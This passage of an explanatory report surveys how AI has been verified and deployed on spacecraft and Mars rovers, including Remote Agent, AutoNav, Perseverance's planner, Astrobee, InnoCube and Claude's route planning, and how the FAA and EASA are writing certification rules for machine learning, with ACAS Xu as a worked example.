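A model checker can explore all those orders. In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center rewrote part of the executive's core, about 3,000 lines of code, as a 500-line model for a checker called SPIN. This part of the executive let each task reserve the conditions it needed, such as having the camera on, so that no other task could change them. The group used SPIN to check that every task released its reservations before it ended, and that a task would always be notified if a condition it relied on stopped holding.

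The checking exposed five errors. One only made the program repeat some work, while the other four arose when tasks interleaved in unexpected ways. In one of these four, a task that monitored the spacecraft for changes could check, find none, and then miss a change that occurred just before it went to sleep. The same mistake, in a different part of the code, later blocked the executive in flight. Havelund and colleagues had suggested a critical section as the remedy in 1997.

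They give two reasons why nobody caught the second instance. Their project was meant to evaluate the checking method, and they had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole program. Programmers also wrote the faulty code only after the 1997 work had ended.

In the CoRecursive interview, Garret recalls that a formal proof and long ground tests had made the developers "very confident". He had designed the executive's language to prevent this kind of problem. But a proof covers only the code that was modeled, and Havelund and colleagues had simplified that code by hand without showing that their model preserved all of the code's errors.

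After the failure, the Ames group tested whether it could find the error itself. On the afternoon of Friday 21 May, it had the executive's code but did not know where the error was. Some members read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and passed them to the others without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the others had written a small model of the code in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built after the 1997 work, translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock.

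The exercise shows that model checking could have found this error, but is weaker evidence that it would have. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and people in both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. They used the checker only to confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code. Checking the whole program would also have been slow, since writing the 1997 model of one part had taken about 12 working weeks.

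### How far one short trial goes

The deadlock came from a conventional programming mistake that could occur in any program that runs several tasks at once, not from the models of the spacecraft. Bernard and colleagues admit that they focused their tests on the models and tested the engines only as a by-product. They recommend checking the engines with formal methods, which is expensive, but they argue that several missions could share the cost because the engines stay the same.

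The models lack this advantage because each mission needs new ones. Bernard and colleagues call checking the models one of their biggest challenges. Even a small change took laborious analysis, because different parts of a model could rest on conflicting, undocumented assumptions. They also had no method for stating the limits within which the Remote Agent was guaranteed to behave correctly, even though it used models instead of rules.

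Livingstone correctly diagnosed all four staged faults, which shows that the method worked on a real spacecraft's computer. Four successes could happen by chance even if the true success rate were only 50 per cent, so most of the evidence for Livingstone's reliability comes from the hundreds of tests on the ground. The models already covered all four faults, so they did not test how it would handle a fault outside the models.

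The lost message was the closest the flight came to testing brittleness. The developers knew that the Remote Agent depended on receiving every message, but had decided that repeating the messages regularly was beyond the scope of the experiment. When one message went missing, the program continued with incorrect information about the engine's state. The result might have been worse if the next steps of the plan had depended on that state.

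The flight also provides little information about how often the Remote Agent would fail. The program ran for 35 hours in total, and a software error stopped the first of its two runs. It could still meet all of the flight's objectives, because these were capabilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board or recovering from a fault.

The people involved disagreed about whether the experiment had made NASA more willing to use highly autonomous software. Nayak and colleagues thought it had, and pointed out that the managers had approved an entirely new scenario within days of the failure. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, calls it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster", and blames it for the lack of autonomous NASA missions since. The latter claim is too strong if it includes planning software, because NASA later flew an experimental planner on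 an Earth satellite.

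## Where space missions have let AI act

The Remote Agent flew for 35 hours as an experiment. Other AI programs have worked on real missions for years, some on the ground and some on board. For each one, engineers had to choose which decisions the program would make and what would protect the spacecraft if the program was wrong.

### Expert systems in Shuttle mission control

In the early years of the Space Shuttle, flight controllers read numbers off their console screens and typed them into small personal computers for analysis. NASA then wanted to fly more missions without hiring many more controllers, which is the first reason *Real Time Data Acquisition For Expert Systems in Unix Workstations* (Muratore, Heindel and Murphy) gives for automating more of mission control.

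*Space Shuttle telemetry monitoring by expert systems in mission control* describes two programs that NASA first used on STS-26, the first Shuttle flight after the Challenger accident, in September 1988. One, written in CLIPS, monitored the Shuttle's communications and data systems, and the other monitored its main engines. Both interpreted telemetry, the readings that the Shuttle sent to the ground, and a flight controller decided what to do about their conclusions.

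If a program missed an engine fault, the controller might have missed it too, and a false alarm might have led to an unnecessary abort. The engines burned for only about eight and a half minutes on the way to orbit, so the controller had little time to question the program. The pilots in the route-planning experiments had a similar role, and some of them accepted a poor suggestion. It is also hard to tell from the real flights how often the programs were wrong, because an alert controller could correct a mistake before it affected anything.

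The people who ran these programs worried about verification. *Expert system verification concerns in an operations environment* treats verification requirements as critical to moving expert systems from development into daily use. It compares these systems with the conventional software that already supported Shuttle flights, and many of the verification methods it proposes are similar to those for conventional software. Kelley and colleagues reached much the same view when they reviewed the space station's rules.

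Expert systems could be slow to reach daily use. One helped controllers monitor the Shuttle's navigation as it approached another spacecraft, and also kept a log and filled in forms. *Onboard navigation rendezvous expert system* reports that it had been in development for six years, during which its hardware, software and staff all changed. Real telemetry also caused problems. Developers of a program that monitored parts of the Shuttle's robot arm had to handle readings that were late, erratic or missing. A rule that treats a missing reading as zero, for example, can report a fault that isn't there.

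### The Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One

NASA launched the Earth Observing One satellite in 2000 to test new instruments for photographing the Earth. From 2003 it also carried the Autonomous Sciencecraft software, which chose some of the satellite's observations. The software searched images on board for events such as volcanic eruptions, floods and melting snow. If it found one, it could plan another observation on a later orbit without waiting for instructions. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes the aim as better and more timely scientific data.

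The software had a planner, which scheduled observations, and an executive, which turned the schedule into commands. Beneath both was the satellite's ordinary flight software, with its own fault protection. Each layer could stop some errors from the layer above. For example, an instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so the planner's model paired every instruction to switch an instrument on with one to switch it off in time. The executive timed the instrument separately, and both it and the fault protection would switch the instrument off if it passed the limit. An error in the planner could therefore overheat an instrument only if both other safeguards also failed. The layers had limits only for hazards that someone had listed.

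A poor choice of target would have wasted an observation. Losing the satellite would have been much worse, but it had already finished its planned mission, so NASA was risking less than with a new spacecraft. Before the flight, engineers tested the software with expected values, extreme values and random variations. *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* includes results from ground and orbital tests. The developers also published descriptions of several anomalies from the flight tests and the changes they made to prevent them from recurring.

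JPL engineers Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the planner worked on Earth Observing One for over 12 years between 2003 and 2017, which they class as operational use. A related planner flew for 14 months on a small satellite called IPEX, and another ran for about two weeks on a satellite called ASTERIA in 2019, both as demonstrations. The long service on Earth Observing One shows that a planner can be dependable enough to run a satellite's observations when other software guards the equipment. However, orbit is a fairly predictable environment. Reich and Chien thought that the style of testing used for Earth Observing One would not be sufficient for a Mars rover, whose surroundings and activities vary much more.

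### Choosing rocks and driving on Mars

A radio signal can take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so engineers normally send a rover a whole day's instructions at once.

One early job for AI was choosing which rocks to study. On the Curiosity rover, a program called AEGIS searches photographs for the kind of rock scientists have specified, then aims a laser instrument at the best match to determine its composition. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that, over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS picked the material scientists most wanted more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent expected without intelligent targeting. If AEGIS chooses badly, the rover takes one measurement of a less interesting rock.

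Driving carries more risk. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never left it. Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, uses the AutoNav program to avoid such hazards. Human planners send the rover waypoints, fixed points along a route, and AutoNav maps the ground from the rover's cameras and picks a path between the waypoints. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that Perseverance's odometer reached 45.22 kilometres on 11 October 2026, a record for another world.

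The share of this distance that AutoNav controlled depends on the definition. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) gives about 90 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for Spirit and Opportunity. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also gives an autonomous share of over 90 per cent, but its breakdown up to December 2025 shows that the rover was free to steer round obstacles for only 75 per cent of the distance. For another 23 per cent, it followed the path sent from Earth regardless of what its cameras showed. The higher figure may include drives on which the rover mapped the ground without acting on the map.

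AutoNav drives only within declared limits. Planners can mark keep-out zones, and the rover stops if it tilts or slips too much. At landing, AutoNav's tilt limit was 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. That was enough for most of the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 the slopes and rocks exceeded AutoNav's limits and it could not drive. Engineers ran thousands of simulations and have since raised the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees.

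Another program, visual odometry, compares successive photographs to measure how far the rover has moved, which reveals whether its wheels are slipping. It works 99.83 per cent of the time. But in late 2024 Perseverance crossed 75 metres of hillside so featureless that the program often found nothing to track. That stretch was under 0.2 per cent of the distance driven by December 2025, yet it produced 42 per cent of all the program's failures. An average over the whole mission would have badly underestimated the risk there. The program reported its failures, and the rover stopped. On a later drive, the planners switched off the usual stop and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They judged this acceptable because the ground was firm and the rover could free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres.

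The human planners made a similar mistake elsewhere. They expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. It was much looser, and several drives stopped early.

Perseverance recently began working out its own position by matching its photographs to a map made from orbit. Its main computer is too slow for this, so engineers use a faster commercial processor that came with the rover's helicopter. The processor has no protection against radiation, and at least 46 of its memory cells have become unreliable. The software avoids the known bad cells, runs the calculation at least twice, and accepts the answer only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed and the next two agreed. Maimone and colleagues describe this as the first time a processor without radiation protection contributed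 to a NASA Mars rover's safety assessment on board. Repeating the calculation guards against random memory errors, but not against a mistake in the map-matching method.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

In October 2023 Perseverance began using an onboard planner that rearranges its daily schedule. Earlier rovers followed a fixed timetable, and engineers allowed extra time for every activity in case it ran long. A study of Curiosity found that activities took 28 per cent less time than planned on average, so the rover was often awake with nothing to do. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains how the new planner recovers some of this time.

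People still choose Perseverance's activities and set limits, such as the lowest permitted battery charge. The planner decides when each activity starts, when the rover sleeps, and when to warm its motors. It places activities in order of priority, gives each one a slot that meets all the limits, and never goes back to try a different arrangement. This may not produce the best timetable, but it keeps the calculation short. The Remote Agent, which did revise its choices, took at least 50 minutes to make a plan. Perseverance's engineers wanted their planner to take less than a minute on a computer that runs at 133 megahertz and has many other jobs.

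A separate part of the software checks whether each activity is ready to start. If a motor is colder than expected, this software can extend the heating and delay the drive. If the delay grows too long, it cancels that attempt, and the planner tries to reschedule the activity. The rover's fault protection can also intervene. A serious error could still drain the battery or damage a cold motor on a rover that cost billions of dollars.

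The team therefore tested the planner much as engineers test other flight software, linking each requirement to the tests that supplied evidence for it. It checked the first release's 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests. Some tests reused timetables that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars, with the new planner in control. Testing began after the rover had operated for about 500 Martian days, so the team had records of real temperatures and delays and dropped a formal campaign of randomised simulations. Reich and Chien say that campaign would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

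The team also simplified the software to make it easier to trust. It replaced an iterative approximation with a lookup table, which guarantees that the step ends. It also tried a model that predicted how long each calculation would take. The model would have improved the schedule, but the team left it out because the gain did not justify testing the extra code.

According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), by December 2025 the planner had run the rover on more than 700 Martian days and carried out over 12,000 activities. It revised the timetable about 16 times a day. This is much better evidence than the Remote Agent's 35 hours. But even if the planner never endangered the rover in that time, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would do so less than about once in 6,000 hours.

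### Learned systems in 2025

Engineers write an onboard planner's rules and models by hand. In 2025 several teams tried programs that had learned from examples or simulations.

On 13 February 2025, Stanford researchers tested a neural network on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies around inside the International Space Station. The network proposed a path, and a conventional program refined it until it met all the limits on movement and avoided a virtual obstacle. Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) describes this as the first demonstration that machine learning could safely help guide a robot on the station.

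The benefit was speed. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Flight Validation of Learning-Based Trajectory Optimization for the Astrobee Free-Flyer*, counted how many steps the conventional program needed with and without the network's proposal:

| Task | Steps without the network | Steps with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Straight movement | 2,096 | 2,357 |
| Movement with rotation | 634 | 254 |
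| Obstacle like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 |
| Unfamiliar obstacle | 2,855 | 3,065 |

The network helped on difficult tasks that resembled its training and slightly slowed the calculation when the obstacle was unfamiliar. Every final path was still physically possible, so the network's brittleness was harmless. A bad proposal added computing time instead of causing a collision. The delay could have become a safety problem if the robot had needed an answer within a strict time limit.

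A German team gave a neural network more direct control. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a network in simulation to control InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns by spinning small internal wheels, and then sent the network to the satellite. On 30 October 2025, it turned the satellite to a chosen direction in 114 seconds, with an error of less than 1 degree on each axis. The team calls this the first successful test of an AI attitude controller in orbit. An earlier project had tried to fly an AI controller on a European satellite, but full control by AI never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

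A runtime monitor called the Safety Cage ran alongside the network. It would switch the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second or if a wheel exceeded its limit, and an operator would then have to restart the experiment. The limits kept the wheels below a tenth of their top speed, so even a badly wrong command could store only a little spin. Each unsupervised test lasted 15 minutes at most. The satellite could safely tumble with its controller off because it has solar panels on every long side, but fast spinning could strain the antennas and interrupt communication.

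The network worked despite problems that the simulation had left out. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and their sensors reported false jumps in speed. In December the network completed seven turns in a row to within 1 degree. The last six took 69 seconds on average, compared with 37 in simulation. The satellite's usual controller reached the same accuracy in only three of seven turns, though its designers had not tuned it for precision. The satellite measured its direction by adding up its own gyroscope readings, so a gyroscope error would have distorted both the controller's input and the researchers' measure of its accuracy. Djebko and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of relative performance.

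JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model, chose the waypoints for trial drives of 210 and 246 metres on 8 and 10 December 2025. Claude ran on Earth and used orbital images and slope data. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables before sending them.

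JPL's article says the AI planned the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a larger human role, in which engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving, then reviewed its plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, photographs from the ground showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images Claude had used, and the drivers split that part of the route into smaller segments. AutoNav could still steer the rover around obstacles between waypoints.

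Two successful drives cannot show how often the model would choose a dangerous route, especially because people had corrected its plans. The simulation can predict where the rover will go on ground that engineers have described correctly, but Summerland Trail was looser than it looked. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve planning time. In October 2026 Verma wrote that the team was still exploring generative AI for proposing routes.

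### What decided which jobs AI received

In each of these missions, AI received some decisions, while people or conventional software kept others:

| System | Decisions given to AI | Decisions kept by people or conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle expert systems | Whether readings indicated a fault | How to respond |
| Earth Observing One | What to observe next, and when | Instrument limits, fault protection |
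| AEGIS | Which rock to measure | What kind of rock to look for |
| AutoNav | The path between waypoints | Waypoints, keep-out zones, tilt limits |
| Perseverance's planner | When to work, sleep and warm up | Which activities to do, battery limits, fault protection |
| Astrobee's network | A first guess at a path | The final path |
| InnoCube's network | Commands to the wheels | Limits on speed and spin, shutdown |
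| Claude's route planning | Waypoints | Review, simulation, the final commands |

Reliability rules partly explain this division. NASA classifies software by its use, not by whether it contains AI, and Perseverance's planner went through the mission's ordinary process. The rules matter indirectly because every feature needs evidence, which is why the planner's team left out one that would have helped.

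Computing hardware affects how and where the AI runs more than which decisions it makes. Perseverance's planner never revises its choices because the rover's processor is slow. But InnoCube's network takes only 38 milliseconds to produce a command on a 40-megahertz chip, and it needs to produce only one per second. A large language model could not run on either spacecraft's main computer, so Claude planned its routes from Earth.

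Missions turn to AI mostly because of cost. NASA automated mission control to avoid hiring more staff, and Perseverance's robotic operations team lost 25 people, more than half its members, between September 2024 and December 2025. Because of budget cuts, it could replace only 40 per cent of them.

Managers' caution has the opposite effect, and that caution varies with the value of the spacecraft. Curiosity's team sent 13 small repairs to its running software in ten years, about one every nine months, while Perseverance's team has sent about one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute much of the difference to greater caution about risk, because Perseverance must still be working when a future lander arrives to collect its samples.

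The most consistent difference between the permitted jobs and the others seems to be whether the spacecraft can stop safely. A rover can halt and wait for advice, and InnoCube can tumble. This explanation rests on a handful of cases that teams chose to publish, and proposals that managers rejected are much harder to find. It does fit the fact that none of these programs used AI to control a vehicle with people on board, although Astrobee flew inside a crewed station. An engineer who worked on Orion, NASA's capsule for taking astronauts to the Moon, writes on the website of the self-driving truck company Kodiak that an error in Orion's software could mean "losing a crew". Orion entered the atmosphere at roughly 25,000 miles per hour, and a capsule cannot pause during reentry while engineers diagnose a fault.

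AI's successes on Mars are limited evidence of how reliable it would be in more dangerous jobs. Perseverance's visual odometry fails about once in 600 attempts, and the usual result is a shorter drive. A landing program that failed as often, with no safe way to stop, would destroy about one spacecraft in 600.

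## How aviation authorities are writing rules for AI

Aviation authorities have to publish rules that any manufacturer can follow, whereas space agencies can weigh the risks of AI one mission at a time. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have been working on such rules for several years. Their existing methods are meant for software designed by people, but many of the functions companies now want to install learned their behaviour from examples.

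### What a learned component breaks

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, lists three assumptions behind current certification: engineers work from requirements and models, people design software that others can understand and audit, and every piece of source code traces back to something the system has to do.

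In a conventional program that finds runways in camera images, an engineer could point to the lines of code that detect the runway's edges. A neural network that does the same job instead contains thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the network's answers matched the labels on a set of images. Each weight affects the answer to nearly every image, so no group of weights corresponds to the requirement "find the runway from three kilometres away". Structural coverage is also uninformative, because the code mostly multiplies and adds in a loop, and a single image can run every line.

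The problems with tracing and coverage are old. Rule-based systems have them too, because their code is also a small general procedure, and their behaviour comes from stored data that coverage tools don't measure.

Rule-based programs and neural networks each have advantages. People can read a rule and dispute it, which they can't do with a single weight in a network. A specialist might also notice a missing rule by reading the knowledge base. A network's output doesn't reveal a gap in its training, because the network produces an answer for any image, so engineers have to look for the gap in the data. However, a simple network does the same number of calculations for every input, so engineers can predict its response time much more easily than a rule-based program's. Its answer also doesn't depend on which rule fires first.

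A neural network whose weights no longer change will normally give the same answer to the same input. Chance enters mainly during training, where a different random starting point produces a different network. EUROCAE's web page for its WG-114 committee describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for most of the components now under discussion. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes a more useful distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after release, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. WG-114's draft standard excludes learning AI.

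### Levels of AI and the person's role

EASA sorts AI by its relationship with the person who uses it. EASA (2026) described four levels to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September:

| Level | What the AI does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting old inspection photographs |
| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide | The Ohio State route planner |
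| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Flying a new route while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone that replans its own flight |

EASA considers the safety risk and how far people rely on the output as well as the system's level, because even a Level 1 program can contribute to an accident, for example by suggesting that a pilot fly through a gap between two storms (the example is not EASA's). It asks for more evidence as the risk and reliance increase.

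EASA proposes that a software tool aviation companies use on the ground may need no approval of its own if something else fully and independently checks its output. For SRI's loading planner, most of the scrutiny would move to the small program that checks each plan's balance. Engineers can examine that program completely, but balance is not the only thing that matters in a loading plan.

EASA groups its expectations under AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. On oversight, it says that a person "in the loop" needs training, suitable alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover. It says that having a person there is not enough, as the route-planner experiment also suggested.

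EASA and the FAA differ over how to describe the relationship between people and AI. EASA's guidance describes Level 2 as "human-AI teaming". The FAA tells designers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a person, and argues that AI cannot be a copilot or a member of the crew. It is concerned that describing AI in human terms blurs who is responsible and leads pilots to expect human kinds of mistakes. The disagreement is partly about words, because both authorities want a person or company to answer for the system. But the FAA's warning matters in practice, because pilots need to anticipate mistakes like MYCIN's, which a human colleague would be unlikely to make.

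### Declaring where a component may be used

An operational design domain is the set of declared conditions under which an AI component may be used. For the runway detector, it might include the distance and angle of approach, the time of day, cloud, rain, and the width and markings of the runway. Developers of expert systems usually left this scope unstated.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that under EASA's approach the declared domain must also provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the training data. Engineers can then check whether the data cover the domain, which is laborious even for a simple component. If they list eight conditions and divide each into five bands, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, so a million images would provide fewer than three per combination on average. Common combinations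 would have thousands, while rain at dusk on an unusually narrow runway might have none.

Flight crews or software can also use the declaration during a flight. If the component is approved only for daylight, the time and the aircraft's position are enough to determine when to switch it off. Conditions missing from the declaration are harder to detect. If an operational design domain for the invented cooling-loop program had left out temperature, cold coolant would still have caused the false report of a leak. Engineers can add a detector that measures how far a new input is from the training data, but the detector is also statistical and can miss unfamiliar inputs.

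EASA states what developers must achieve without prescribing how. According to the 2026 study, no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting these objectives. EASA has tried to fill this gap by commissioning MLEAP, a two-year research project, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project examined how to tell whether data are complete, whether a model will perform as well on new inputs, and whether small disturbances change its answers.

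### A development process shaped like a W

Engineers often draw the development of conventional software as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each stage against the one opposite. For machine learning EASA extends this into a W, because the developers build and check the component twice, first as a trained model and then as the software that runs on the aircraft. EASA calls the evidence from this process learning assurance. For the runway detector it would go roughly as follows:

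1. Engineers write requirements for the detector and declare its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label images, check them against the domain, and set aside a test set that nobody uses for training.
3. They choose the type of network and the training method, record the choices, and train the model.
4. They measure the trained model's performance on the test set and its response to disturbances such as glare. This completes the first V.
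5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which may mean storing its weights with fewer digits.
6. They test the converted version on that computer, because rounding can change some answers.
7. They independently check the data and the learning process, then verify the finished component against the requirements from step 1.

Traceability is still possible in a weaker form. Engineers cannot link a requirement to particular weights, but they can link it to the data that represent it and the tests that check whether the system meets it. For example, a requirement to find narrow runways in rain can be traced to a set of training images, a separate set of test images, and a measured error rate.

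The joint committee's draft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, applies learning assurance to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need, treated as a single unit. Existing standards still cover the aircraft, the systems that contain the constituent, and ordinary software.

The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stay fixed in service. It will go no higher than assurance level C, so it will not cover software whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. It will also exclude information security and human factors.

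The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance." A learned component has a measurable error rate that nobody expects to be zero, so its developers have to say how many errors are acceptable. This is a change from DO-178C, which does not require this for conventional software, and it comes closer to the open calculation of uncertainty that Littlewood and Strigini wanted.

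The schedule for ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025 the committee was answering about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It expected a report on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, in June 2027.

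### Europe's two proposals

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft for public comment, so manufacturers do not have to comply with it. NPA 2025-07 contains general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, and cites the draft of ED-324. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

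A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the task, lists 17 regulations or groups of rules to amend, covering subjects from aircraft design and pilots' licences to drones and ground handling. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but by 10 September 2026 EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

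EASA is addressing machine learning before knowledge-based AI. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, recognises "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as a branch of AI but covers only machine learning. It reports that most applications EASA receives involve learning, but that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods. According to Aviación al Día, NPA 2025-07 likewise covers data-driven AI, with a later extension to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems foreseen.

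In June, EASA (2026) announced a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 AI and symbolic AI, the older approach that includes knowledge-based systems. Comments closed on 12 August. A concept paper is guidance for discussion and has less force than a proposed rule, so regulatory work on knowledge-based systems is at an earlier stage.

The order makes some sense, because most applicants propose learned systems and DO-178C already covers much of what a rule-based program needs. But guidance on data leaves open questions about rules, such as how to show that a rule set is complete or who should judge an expert's knowledge. The requirement to declare an operational design domain would apply directly to rule-based systems, and it addresses the main cause of brittleness in the older ones.

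It is also unclear which rule-based programs count as AI. The AI Act covers systems that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. But the Act's introductory text excludes systems that automatically carry out operations using only rules written by people. A program like MYCIN would therefore count, while the final C version of Langley's cockpit panel might not. If so, a manufacturer could move a function out of the AI rules by recoding it, without changing the knowledge in it or filling any gaps.

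### The FAA's incremental approach

The FAA published the first version of its AI roadmap in 2024. The 31-page plan does not set requirements. Its principles include using existing aviation rules wherever they are adequate, starting with lower-risk uses, and adopting industry consensus standards, such as the one the joint committee is writing. The FAA says it will update the roadmap.

Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA's roadmap puts fully autonomous airliners at around 2050, whereas the FAA does not predict how quickly aviation will adopt AI. Until a standard exists, a company that wants to use AI has to develop its own method of showing that the system is safe and get the FAA to agree to that method. The FAA considers this flexible but acknowledges that uncertainty about which methods it will accept keeps products off the market.

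*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also continuing doubt about how to certify them with confidence.

### A collision-avoidance network in detail

Collision avoidance is the best-studied example, because engineers already have a conventional version to compare with a neural network. Since the 1990s airliners have carried TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers built a probabilistic model of encounters and gave each outcome a penalty, very high for a collision and low for an unnecessary manoeuvre. A computer calculated the expected penalty for every piece of advice in every situation and stored the results in a table.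 The FAA describes this as machine learning, but the table does not change in flight, and the system looks up the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers at Stanford University trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, which together needed under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice (no turn, or a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

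Each network has six layers of 50 units between its input and output, with about 13,300 weights and constants in total. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each of the 300 units contains one decision, whether the result is positive, so a modest set of tests could produce both outcomes in most of them. But these outcomes could in principle combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and structural coverage at level B would require testing almost none of these combinations.

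In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used mathematical proof instead. They specified properties that the networks should have, and their program, Reluplex, searched for an input that violated each one. A unit known to be on or off follows a simple linear equation. Reluplex used this to rule out huge numbers of on/off combinations at once, and split the problem into cases only where it had to. If it finished without finding a violation, the property held for every input in the stated range.

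Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never give "no turn" the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It also found an input that broke a different property. The network should have advised either no turn or a continued gentle left turn, but it advised something else. Testers might never have tried that input. Some of the searches took more than a day, even for networks this small.

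These properties are minimum competency requirements, so they cover only what somebody thought to state. The proof about approaching aircraft applied to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. At those speeds they would cross the 300-foot band in less than a sixth of a second, so a system that gives advice once a second would usually give none while they were in it. A useful guarantee needs many such properties that together cover the encounters that matter. The proofs also treated numbers as exact, whereas a real computer rounds them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding can make a neural network violate a property that a verifier has "proved" for it.

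A runtime monitor offers a second safeguard. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid for ACAS Xu that uses the networks where analysis shows they agree with the original table, and keeps the relevant parts of the table for the rest. This works because a correct table exists, but no table lists the right answer for every possible photograph of a runway. A runway detector would need a different monitor, perhaps one that compares the detected position with satellite navigation.

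A simpler monitor for collisions could check only the advice "no turn". Let r be the other aircraft's position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity. If neither turns, they are closest after

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

seconds, at a distance of |r + vt|. Suppose that the other aircraft is 6,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to one side, and approaches at 200 metres per second. It will be closest after 30 seconds, at 300 metres. If the limit is 500 metres, the monitor overrides the network and orders a turn. Engineers could check these few lines of code as thoroughly as level A demands. However, the calculation assumes that both aircraft fly straight, and a faulty position sensor would mislead the monitor and the network together.

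### From error rates to failure rates

A network's error rate does not translate directly into a failure rate for the aircraft. Suppose a network gives advice once a second and its failure could have major effects, so it is allowed one failure in 100,000 hours. If every wrong piece of advice counted as a failure, the network could be wrong only once in 360 million times.

One wrong second usually does little harm, so suppose that a failure takes five wrong answers in a row and that the network is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, such a run would begin about once in 2.8 million hours, well within the limit. But a situation hardly changes from one second to the next, so a network that is wrong now will often be wrong again. If each wrong answer has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, a run of five happens more than twice an hour. The network is 99 per cent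 accurate in both cases, so developers need to measure how errors cluster as well as overall accuracy.

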